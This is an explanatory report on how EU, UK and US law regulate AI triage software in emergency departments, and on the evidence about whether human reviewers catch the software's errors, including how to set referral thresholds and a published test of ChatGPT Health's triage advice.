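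Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys a system must follow its instructions, monitor it, suspend it if it appears dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. AuntMinnieEurope's *One tool, many rulebooks* gives the example of a radiologist in Vienna whose triage tool has flagged three chest scans as high priority. She agrees with two and overrides one. A nurse who needed a doctor's permission to change a triage level would not have the authority that Article 26 requires.

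The Act's weak point is staffing, because it sets no ratio of patients to overseers. A hospital could assign one nurse to watch three waiting rooms and argue that it had met the duty. Regulators would have to show that the oversight was ineffective, and the logs would be their best evidence. The hospital would struggle to defend itself if the logs showed that a nurse responsible for 60 patients an hour had opened four records all night.

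Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system listed in Annex III. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls for the most exhaustive analysis of possible discrimination when triage is highly autonomous. The guide tells hospitals to assess every high-risk system, which goes further than Article 27. That article covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so it does not require an assessment for a triage product that is high-risk only by another route.

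### December 2027 or August 2028

Hospitals and developers do not have to meet these high-risk duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The law firm CMS lists medical devices under the later date.

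Triage software that is also a medical device could be high-risk under either Article 6(1) or point 5(d). According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), Article 6(1) applies if the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, and also needs a third party's assessment. A class IIb urgency score meets both conditions. Under the Commission's draft, it is therefore classified under Article 6(1), and point 5(d) covers the triage systems that Article 6(1) does not. On this reading, the high-risk rules apply to the urgency score from 2 August 2028.

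Lawyers have read the same draft differently. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the two routes apply at the same time, so a triage device must satisfy both. If that reading is right, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027.

August 2028 is the likelier date for most triage software because it fits the draft guidelines better. The Commission states separately that triage systems which are not medical devices belong under point 5(d), and its emergency department example has no clinical or diagnostic function. Osborne Clarke's reading has some support in the Act, since Article 6(2) makes the Annex III systems high-risk in addition to those under Article 6(1). The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, so a cautious developer would prepare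 for December 2027.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, but only for systems listed in Annex III. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, concludes that this right excludes decisions made with medical devices. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 paper *Regulating AI-Driven Triage*, counts it among the rights that protect triage patients. Both could be correct, but for different products. On the Commission's reading, patients could demand an explanation under the Act if a non-clinical program had placed them in the queue, but not if a certified device had.

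If a system is on the market before its start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep an unchanged model outside the rules indefinitely, which gives it a reason not to update the model. American change control plans are meant to remove the same incentive.

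Apart from the dates, the July amendment changes little for triage devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Medical devices stayed in Section A. However, the amendment lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission seems unlikely to limit Article 14 this way, because the Medical Device Regulation has no detailed counterpart.

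The Commission's pending proposal of December 2025 to reform device law would move medical devices to Section B as well, so the high-risk duties would apply to them only through later rules made under device law. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, notes that the proposal would also relax the classification of certain devices. Any triage product that no longer needed an outside assessment would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1).

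RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would weaken safety by reducing independent checks. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, and the member states must agree to any final text, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

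Oddly, if the move to Section B survives, Article 14's oversight duty may still apply from December 2027 to software that sorts patients in a waiting room without any clinical assessment, while oversight of software that estimates each patient's risk of a heart attack would depend on rules that nobody has yet written.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. The Court of Justice has held that the article prohibits such decisions, so a patient does not have to invoke it.

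That ruling, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to banks. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because the banks chose whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, applicants would have lost their protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

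An A3 triage system plainly makes a solely automated decision, and so does a system that handles the clear cases and defers the doubtful ones. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software of this kind, which shows a professional the original image only in borderline cases. Nobody looks at the images in the clear cases, so Article 22 can apply to those patients even though a doctor sees the borderline ones.

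Decision support is harder to classify. Data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, which means that a competent person with the power to change the result must actually consider it. Van Kolfschooten thinks that how much weight clinicians give to software is unresolved and must be judged case by case, and that the SCHUFA ruling makes a broad reading of the law possible. Under such a reading, if a nurse confirms three hundred triage levels a shift without reading them, those decisions might legally count as made without human involvement.

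Evidence of how often nurses change the level the software suggests would be relevant but ambiguous. If they accept 99% of its suggestions, either the software is very good or nobody is checking. Whether nurses corrected the software when it was wrong would show which is true. Unlike SCHUFA, a hospital both runs the software and treats the patient, so she always has one organisation to hold to account. A court may therefore see less need to interpret the word "decision" broadly, which could favour the hospital.

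The effect on the patient must also be significant. Guidance from the data protection authorities gives decisions about access to health services as an example, and van Kolfschooten mentions software that refuses someone emergency care because of their medical history. A place in a queue is less clear-cut because its effect depends on the patient's condition. It is surely significant when a woman having a heart attack is put at level 4, but hardly so when a man with a sprained ankle moves from tenth to eleventh. The hospital can't tell in advance which patients will be significantly affected, so it has to assume that the article applies. Software that can only raise a level the nurse has already set carries less legal risk, though raising one patient's level makes someone else wait longer.

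A solely automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Because triage uses health data, it must also satisfy Article 22(4), which allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or where processing is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of law.

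Hospitals ordinarily use health data under a provision that allows processing to provide care. Article 22(4) does not list that provision, or the one for protecting the life of someone who is unable to consent. The ordinary legal basis for treating an unconscious patient therefore does not permit software alone to decide how urgently she needs care.

In practice this leaves consent or legislation. Consent must be freely chosen and expressly stated, and van Kolfschooten notes that ticking a box is not enough. Someone with crushing chest pain will find it hard to make that choice, and someone newly confused can't make it at all. Consent is probably not free either if refusing means waiting longer. It is more realistic when a person uses an app at home and could ring a nurse instead.

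A national parliament could authorise automated triage by statute. The AI Act could not replace such a statute, because it does not generally provide a legal ground for processing personal data. The statute would need safeguards, usually the rights to have a person intervene, to express one's view and to contest the result. Someone refused a loan can use these rights a week later, but in triage they would have to work within minutes. According to OwnYourAI, *Regulating AI-Driven Triage* finds fully automated triage difficult to justify under Article 22 of the GDPR, partly because the harm may be irreversible, and favours decision support with meaningful human intervention.

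That conclusion seems right for emergency departments as the law stands. It also means that a hospital could run an A3 system with excellent supervision, meet every duty in the EU's AI Act, and still break its GDPR because no person took part in the decision about the woman with nausea.

### The British reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, so long as they tell people about those decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

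The reform loosens the rules for lenders and employers, but it changes much less for triage because it kept a special restriction for health data. A significant decision based even partly on such data still needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract, a legal requirement or legal authorisation. British hospitals therefore face nearly the same choice between consent and legal authority as hospitals in the EU.

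DERM, the skin-cancer system, is certified to act alone, but a clinic that lets it discharge a patient without a dermatologist also needs one of these grounds under data protection law. Consent is easier to obtain in such a clinic than in an emergency department, because a person with a suspicious mole can think about the question and ask for a dermatologist. It is debatable whether an NHS trust's general powers to provide healthcare would count as authorisation if the patient were never asked for consent.

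### Queue and examination in the United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main constraint on emergency departments is the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA), which Congress passed to stop hospitals from turning away people who could not pay. It applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department, which is nearly all of them.

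The duty begins when someone comes to the emergency department and asks for examination or treatment, or someone else asks on their behalf. The hospital must provide an appropriate medical screening examination to find out whether the person has an emergency medical condition. If they do, it must stabilise them or arrange a proper transfer. Under federal regulations, only an individual designated as qualified by the hospital's bylaws or rules may carry out the examination. Hospitals can designate nurses or physician assistants as well as doctors, but they can't designate a computer program, because it is not an individual.

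Triage is a separate step. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces EMTALA, instructs its inspectors that triage determines only the order in which patients are seen, not whether an emergency exists. EMTALA therefore does not require a person to set that order. An A3 system may put the woman with nausea ninth in the queue without breaking the statute, as long as a qualified person eventually examines her.

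Triage software may not send a patient home on its own. Suppose a kiosk at a hospital entrance asks a man about his sore throat, assigns him triage level 5 and prints directions to an urgent care clinic across the road. Even if the advice is sound, the hospital has turned him away without examining him. If a designated nurse or doctor examines him first and finds no emergency, the hospital can lawfully give him the same directions. Software may support that examination, for instance by suggesting questions, as long as the qualified person carries it out.

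Ordering a queue can become a denial of care, because a long enough delay can amount to a refusal to screen. In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a hospital in Puerto Rico where staff gave a woman with chest pain a number and left her waiting for about two hours. She gave up, went to another clinic and died the same day. Software that keeps re-sorting a queue could cause such a delay, because a patient at level 4 may move back each time someone sicker arrives, and the Emergency Severity Index sets no maximum wait.

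EMTALA's duty to examine patients also ends near the edge of hospital property. It covers a person in the hospital car park but not one who consults a chatbot or a nurse line from home, so it does not apply to the software most likely to keep a patient from being examined.

### State rules on licensed decisions

State law decides who may practise medicine or nursing, both in emergency departments, where EMTALA also applies, and elsewhere. Every state requires a licence to diagnose and treat patients. Under national nursing guidelines, a nurse may delegate tasks but not nursing judgement, and deciding who can safely wait requires such judgement. These rules predate autonomous software and concern delegation to other people, so it is uncertain how a licensing board would apply them to a hospital that replaced its triage nurse with an A3 system.

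Some states have passed laws aimed at AI. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only physicians and other competent licensed professionals to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It applies to health insurers and their reviewers, not to triage nurses. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Texas practitioners may use AI in diagnosis but must review the records it creates.

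None of the three laws directly forbids software from ordering an emergency queue. The Illinois law could apply to a crisis chatbot that counsels callers as well as sorting them. The Texas rule comes closest to covering general triage, because assigning a triage level often implies a provisional diagnosis, but reviewing the record later would not necessarily stop a wrong level from taking effect. California's approach is the clearest about who decides, and it would have real force if legislators extended it from insurers to hospitals.

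### When waiting for a person causes harm

A compulsory human step can delay care. Suppose patients arrive at random, 12 an hour on average, and one nurse needs an average of four minutes to triage each. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait for the nurse is 16 minutes. If arrivals rise to 14 an hour, the wait rises to 56 minutes. Staff will notice patients who are obviously dying, but a woman with nausea and a dull ache may sit through the whole delay. Software that took her symptoms and pulse at the door could flag her at once, but a rule requiring a nurse to approve the flag first would delay her care by most of an hour.

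Putting the human step in the right place answers much of this objection. Few of the laws above require a person to approve an increase in urgency before it takes effect. EMTALA does not set the order of the queue, and Article 14 requires that someone be able to reverse the software's decision, not that they confirm it first. Article 22 is more difficult, but a hospital can argue that a provisional flag that brings the nurse to a patient sooner does not replace the nurse's decision. The case for waiting for approval is much stronger when the software recommends lowering a patient's urgency or telling her to stay at home, because the delay then mainly affects people who have been judged able to wait.

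Human review also justifies the delay it causes only if the reviewer catches mistakes, and the evidence on that is mixed. The software's flag is also harder to defend as provisional when staff are very short. If no nurse is free for three hours, the software's order is the only triage decision in force during that time, and a court that followed SCHUFA could well treat it as a decision.

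## Whether human review catches the system's errors

Utah may become the first American state to define in law what a clinician must do for a review of an AI system's output to count. On 24 November 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with a state legislator, published draft language for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft treats a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges the output for that individual patient in advance and is free to change or reject it. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has asked for comments.

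### Five arrangements that do not count

The draft also lists arrangements that fall short of meaningful review:

1. a clinician checks a sample of the outputs;
2. a clinician checks an output after it has reached the patient;
3. a clinician confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
4. the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it;
5. a clinician cannot properly judge an output because of the workload, a shortage of time or missing information.

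Item 4 is stricter than the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act. A nurse may well meet the EU duty by watching the queue and correcting levels after they take effect. In Utah that would not be a review, because an unchanged level doesn't show whether the nurse checked it. If the woman with nausea stays at level 4, the nurse may have agreed with the software or may never have looked.

In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which software renews existing prescriptions. Under the plan described in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that reviewers sample about 10% of them. According to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November 2026, although the state's medical licensing board had recommended in April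 that the pilot be suspended. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects that the sampling stage makes human review episodic.

Reviewing a random sample of outputs is a reasonable way to estimate how often the system makes errors, but it leaves most patients unprotected. A reviewer who checks 10% of outputs can stop only about 10% of the errors, even if they catch every error they see. Sampling is also slow to reveal rare errors. If 1% of outputs were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors more than a third of the time.

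Item 5 covers a nurse who presses the confirmation button three hundred times a shift, but it gives no figures, so a hospital cannot tell whether two minutes per patient is enough. All five items concern clinicians' working conditions, but a nurse with plenty of time and full authority may still accept whatever the screen shows.

### What a catch rate is worth

The number of missed emergencies depends heavily on how often reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a department sees ten emergencies a day and its software gives 5% of them too low a level, or about 182 a year. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors, about 37 emergencies a year (1%) are still missed. If reviewers have come to defer to the software and catch only 20%, 146 a year (4%) are missed, even with the same software and paperwork.

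So is the cost. At two minutes each, 200 reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, most of a nurse's shift.

Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose they wrongly lower the urgency level of 2% of the emergencies that the software got right, which adds 1.9 missed emergencies per 100. If they catch 80% of the software's misses, the total is 2.9 per 100, compared with 5 for the software alone. If they catch only 20%, the total rises to 5.9, and patients would be safer without review. On these figures, review reduces missed emergencies only if reviewers catch more than 38% of the software's misses.

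A hospital could save time by reviewing only the patients whom the software puts at level 4 or 5. If those were 35% of the total, the review time would fall to about two hours and twenty minutes. But nobody would review emergencies that the software put at level 3, and a patient with a heart attack can wait a long time at that level.

### Triage nurses with a recommendation on the screen

The main field evidence comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025). R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States that adopted a tool that recommends a level on the Emergency Severity Index. According to a news report, *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), the study covered 176,648 patients and compared the six months before each department adopted the tool with the six months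 after.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same departments, explains how the tool works. It estimates the patient's chances of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission from their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can assign a different level. On Liu and Liu's scale, this is A1, advisory decision support.

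After the tool was introduced, the share of patients assigned to the less urgent triage levels, 4 and 5, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell by 19 minutes. The researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool. Nurses also identified more of the patients who later needed intensive care or died in hospital, so rating more patients as less urgent does not seem to have endangered the sickest.

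The nurses who most often agreed with the tool generally did better than it would have done alone, while those who least often agreed with it did worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would have matched the tool exactly, so the high-agreement nurses' few departures from it must have improved the results on balance. The low-agreement nurses departed from it often, and mostly for the worse.

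Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been better nurses, who could tell when the tool was right. If so, telling the others to agree more often would bring them up only to the tool's level. The design is also weak because departments change over a year for many reasons besides new software, and because the researchers did not follow patients after they left emergency care. Levin, who led the follow-up, works for Danaher Diagnostics, part of the group that sells the tool.

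A hospital that wants nurses to override a triage tool when they see good reason has to make it safe for them to do so. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, promised its nurses the final say and no penalty for overriding its tool. The article also describes a case in which a nurse overrode the tool and was wrong. A hospital that makes this promise has to accept some wrong overrides, because nurses who fear punishment for them will stop making right ones.

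Reviewers who look closely can change many of a system's recommendations. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, which covered collaboration between emergency physicians and a nurse phone line, physicians reviewed 15,196 calls after software had recommended how soon each caller should get care. They agreed with the software in 56.0% of the calls, lowered the urgency in 34.0% and raised it in 10.0%.

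The 10% amounts to 1,517 callers who, in a physician's judgment, needed care sooner than the software recommended. But the physicians lowered the urgency more than three times as often as they raised it. Many of those reductions were probably sensible, since the software had sent 73% of the callers to immediate care. Each one could still have delayed care for a real emergency, and only the callers' later outcomes can show whether the physicians' changes were correct.

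In another study, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses in a group of New York hospitals to predict which patients would be admitted. According to epocrates' summary, the nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and a machine-learning model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not measurably improve on the model alone. However, predicting admission is different from judging urgency, and triage nurses may have little information about admission that the model lacks. Reviewers are most useful when they can see something the software has no record of, such as a patient whose skin has turned grey.

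### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Field studies like these cannot measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. Experimenters can measure it by planting the errors themselves.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which features the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, even though it should have made the bias visible. Hospitals that rely on such explanations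 to help reviewers catch errors may therefore find that they don't help enough.

A chatbot's errors can mislead physicians even after they have been trained to use AI. In a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in April 2026, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult a chatbot's recommendations. Half received correct recommendations for all six cases, and the other half received recommendations with planted errors in three of them. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

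Reviewers fared better in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations looked better than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, with the model's advice on all but one. Each physician saw the advice in one of three formats, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment.

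| Advice shown | Choices the panel rated optimal | Had physicians always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In these cases, the model alone would have chosen well less than a third of the time, while physicians who saw its single recommendation chose well more than half the time. This is a strong argument against delegating complex cases to a model, even one whose average performance looks good. But none of the three formats of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than physicians made unaided. The physicians were therefore mostly protecting patients from the model's errors, without clearly benefiting from its advice.

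When the screen showed a single recommendation, physicians chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% without it. The increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, which Sivaraman and colleagues read as possible unwarranted reliance. Physicians still improved many decisions by adjusting part of the poor advice, for instance by accepting the recommended amount of fluid but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. These adjusted plans were usually far better than plans that differed more from the recommendation.

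Partial adjustment probably helps less in triage than in dosing, where an answer can be roughly right. If the system assigns level 4 to a woman having a heart attack and a nurse moves her one step, to level 3, she is still in the middle of the queue. The physicians had also volunteered for a quiet online study, and took a median of 106 seconds over each decision.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to emergency conditions. They asked 35 trauma providers to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each provider judged 12 borderline cases drawn from real ones. Providers listened to a spoken report on each case, which averaged 91 seconds, and had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering. They had no support in three cases, a display summarising the patient's information in three, and the same display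 with recommendations on both treatments in six. Of the 12 recommendations each provider saw, nine were right and three were deliberately wrong.

Providers made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendations than with no support, and took no longer. The summary alone made no significant difference. This is good evidence that imperfect advice can help experts under time pressure, but poor evidence that they catch errors. If providers were right 60% of the time on their own (an invented figure), they could reach 75% without catching any errors, by following every recommendation.

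Time pressure seems to make wrong advice harder to resist. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who saw a prediction at the start of a task moved further away from wrong predictions when they had longer to think. The participants were not clinicians. More time would probably also help triage nurses resist wrong advice, but the size of the effect may differ.

All of these experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Between a quarter and half of the advice in the planted-error studies on trauma and diagnosis was wrong, whereas the software in the hypothetical department above misses an emergency once in every 400 patients. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the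 pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of the software's errors as it improves and errors become rarer.

### The reviewer as the person to blame

A hospital may have a reason to keep reviewers who catch few errors, because they can take the blame when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

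Human review at a triage desk could easily leave a nurse blamed for an error she had little chance to catch. Suppose a hospital buys software that lets one nurse handle more patients, and the developer's instructions require a clinician to confirm every triage level. If a woman with nausea is assigned level 4 and then collapses, the log would show which nurse confirmed the level and when. It probably wouldn't show that she had forty seconds to decide, or that the last three hundred recommendations had been fine. Overriding the software also carries legal risk, since mock jurors have judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly when an AI had flagged it.

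Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes nurses having to deal with the problems of imperfect products that had become hospital policy. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a Chinese interview study, nurses had three to five minutes for each patient and only a vague understanding of their own responsibilities when they used AI for triage. Some also praised the software for making decisions faster and more consistent between nurses. These views are compatible, because a tool may be useful most of the time and still leave its user exposed when it fails.

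An investigation that stops at blaming the nurse is unfair to her. It also gives the hospital less reason to ask how many patients she was reviewing, and the developer less reason to find out why the model missed a heart attack. The same error can then recur under a different nurse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* instead calls for a rule that holds people accountable based on who really decided, not who is "easiest to name".

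This argument is very strong against nominal review, but it does not show that all review is nominal. The sepsis physicians did substantially better than the bad advice they were given, and Taylor's high-agreement nurses also improved substantially on decent advice. A hospital can measure whether a particular nurse is doing the same.

### Measuring the catch rate

A hospital could test whether nurses catch the system's errors by occasionally showing a nurse a wrong triage level for a patient whose correct level is already known. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. Old records with known outcomes would be the safest test cases because they cannot harm anyone, but a nurse who can see the waiting room will recognise them as tests. A more realistic method is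 to alter the recommendation for a patient whom a second clinician has already assessed. The hospital must then reveal the test as soon as the nurse responds and never let the altered level reach the queue.

Four such tests a day among 200 patients would take about eight minutes. They would also raise the error rate reviewers see from one in 400 to roughly one in 45, which may keep them more alert.

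The hospital would need to be patient, because a few tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch eight out of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. At four tests a day, the department would complete 50 in under two weeks, but completing 50 for each of ten nurses would take about four months if they shared the tests equally. A department-wide rate is therefore more practical than rates for individual nurses, and it is also fairer because it tests the conditions that all the nurses work in.

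The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers can easily spot a 30-year-old with a sprained ankle at level 1, so catching that error doesn't show that they would catch a realistic and dangerous one, such as an older woman with vague stomach pain at level 4. The hospital should also include test cases with no planted error and count how often reviewers wrongly lower a correct level, because those mistakes can cancel out the benefit of the errors they catch, as calculated above.

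Once a hospital has measured how often human review catches the software's errors, it can compare review procedures. In one procedure, the nurse enters her own triage level before seeing the software's recommendation and reconsiders only if the two differ. This guarantees an independent judgement, but Mastrianni and colleagues note from earlier research that people who commit themselves first tend to accept less of the advice that follows, whether it is right or wrong. They also cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. An emergency department might therefore have nurses enter their own level first only for patients whom the software rates at level 4 or 5.

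A recorded catch rate also makes it harder to blame the nurse for a missed error. If a hospital knows its reviewers catch 20% of planted errors and leaves their workload unchanged, it should expect them to miss real ones. If extra time and better information do not raise the rate, the confirmation step should no longer count as a safeguard, and the software should be judged as if nobody reviewed its output.

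## Deciding how much a missed emergency should count

If nobody effectively reviews a triage system's output, its mistakes reach patients. The system can miss an emergency or send someone to emergency care unnecessarily, and making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Every triage system applies a cost ratio between the two, even if nobody chose it. This ratio is the number of unnecessary emergency referrals that together count as much as one missed emergency.

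### From a cost ratio to a referral threshold

Suppose a system estimates a 12% probability that the woman with nausea is having an emergency. Call that probability p and the cost ratio R. If one unnecessary referral costs 1 unit, a missed emergency costs R units. Letting her wait has an expected cost of p × R, because it does harm only if she is having an emergency. Referring her has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the referral is unnecessary only if she is not. Referral is the better choice when

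p × R > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1 / (1 + R).

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. With R = 5, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the system does not refer her. With R = 10, it is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the system refers her.

Among 100 patients like her, 12 would be having an emergency. Letting them all wait would miss those 12 emergencies, which count as 60 units of harm at R = 5 and 120 units at R = 10. Referring them all would produce 88 unnecessary referrals, which count as 88 units in both cases. Referral therefore becomes the better choice when R rises above about 7.3, even though the woman, the model and its estimate stay the same.

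The formula can also be used to find the R implied by an existing threshold. Referring everyone above a threshold t implies an R of (1 − t)/t. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50%, a common default in classification software, has treated a missed heart attack as no worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital. A model trained on past triage levels learns the balance nurses struck between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. In the earlier example of 10,000 visits, catching 95% of emergencies instead of 80% meant about 37 unnecessary referrals for each extra emergency caught. A hospital that thinks this worthwhile is using an R of at least 37.

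Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, set a threshold for a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a missed cancer at 95 and subtract 15, the harm that patients suffer even when doctors find the cancer in time. They put the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5. Finding a cancer is then worth 80/5 = 16 unnecessary operations, and the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. At that threshold the model catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. The threshold that gives the fewest errors in their data is 31%, at which the model catches 88% of cancers and clears 85% of benign tumours. Choosing 31% is not neutral, because counting errors treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, and it would miss six times as many cancers.

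In triage too, R should include only the harm that prompt care would have prevented, which is large for a heart attack and small for a condition that doctors can treat just as well a week later.

Poor calibration changes the ratio without anyone noticing. If a model reports half of each patient's true risk, a hospital that sets R = 10 refers only patients whose true risk is above 18.2%, which is the threshold for R = 4.5.

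### The test of ChatGPT Health

Chatbots usually give triage advice without any stated weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms, so outsiders have to infer it from the recommendations. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service for health questions, on 9 January 2026, two days after its launch, and published their results in February. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is based on 30 clinical scenarios that the researchers wrote in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

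That produced 960 responses. Each time, the service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency room now. Three physicians had already decided on the right answer for each vignette, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

In 33 of the 64 responses about unambiguous emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For people who could safely stay at home, it gave a more urgent answer than necessary in 64.8% of responses. No single weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms explains both results. A scale with four answers has three thresholds between them, and ChatGPT Health's thresholds seem to have been too low at the mild end and too high at the dangerous end.

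ChatGPT Health did much better with textbook emergencies. After reviewers questioned how few emergencies the test contained, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right, although OpenAI may have updated the model by then. The emergencies it missed were still developing. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In several answers, ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

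When relatives played down a patient's symptoms, the share of recommendations that shifted in either direction rose from 3.3% to 13.3% in borderline cases, where physicians had accepted two answers. In clear cases the remarks had no significant effect. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' replies to their reviewers. The effect was therefore smaller than some coverage implied. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), for example, reported that the majority of recommendations shifted toward less urgent care after such remarks.

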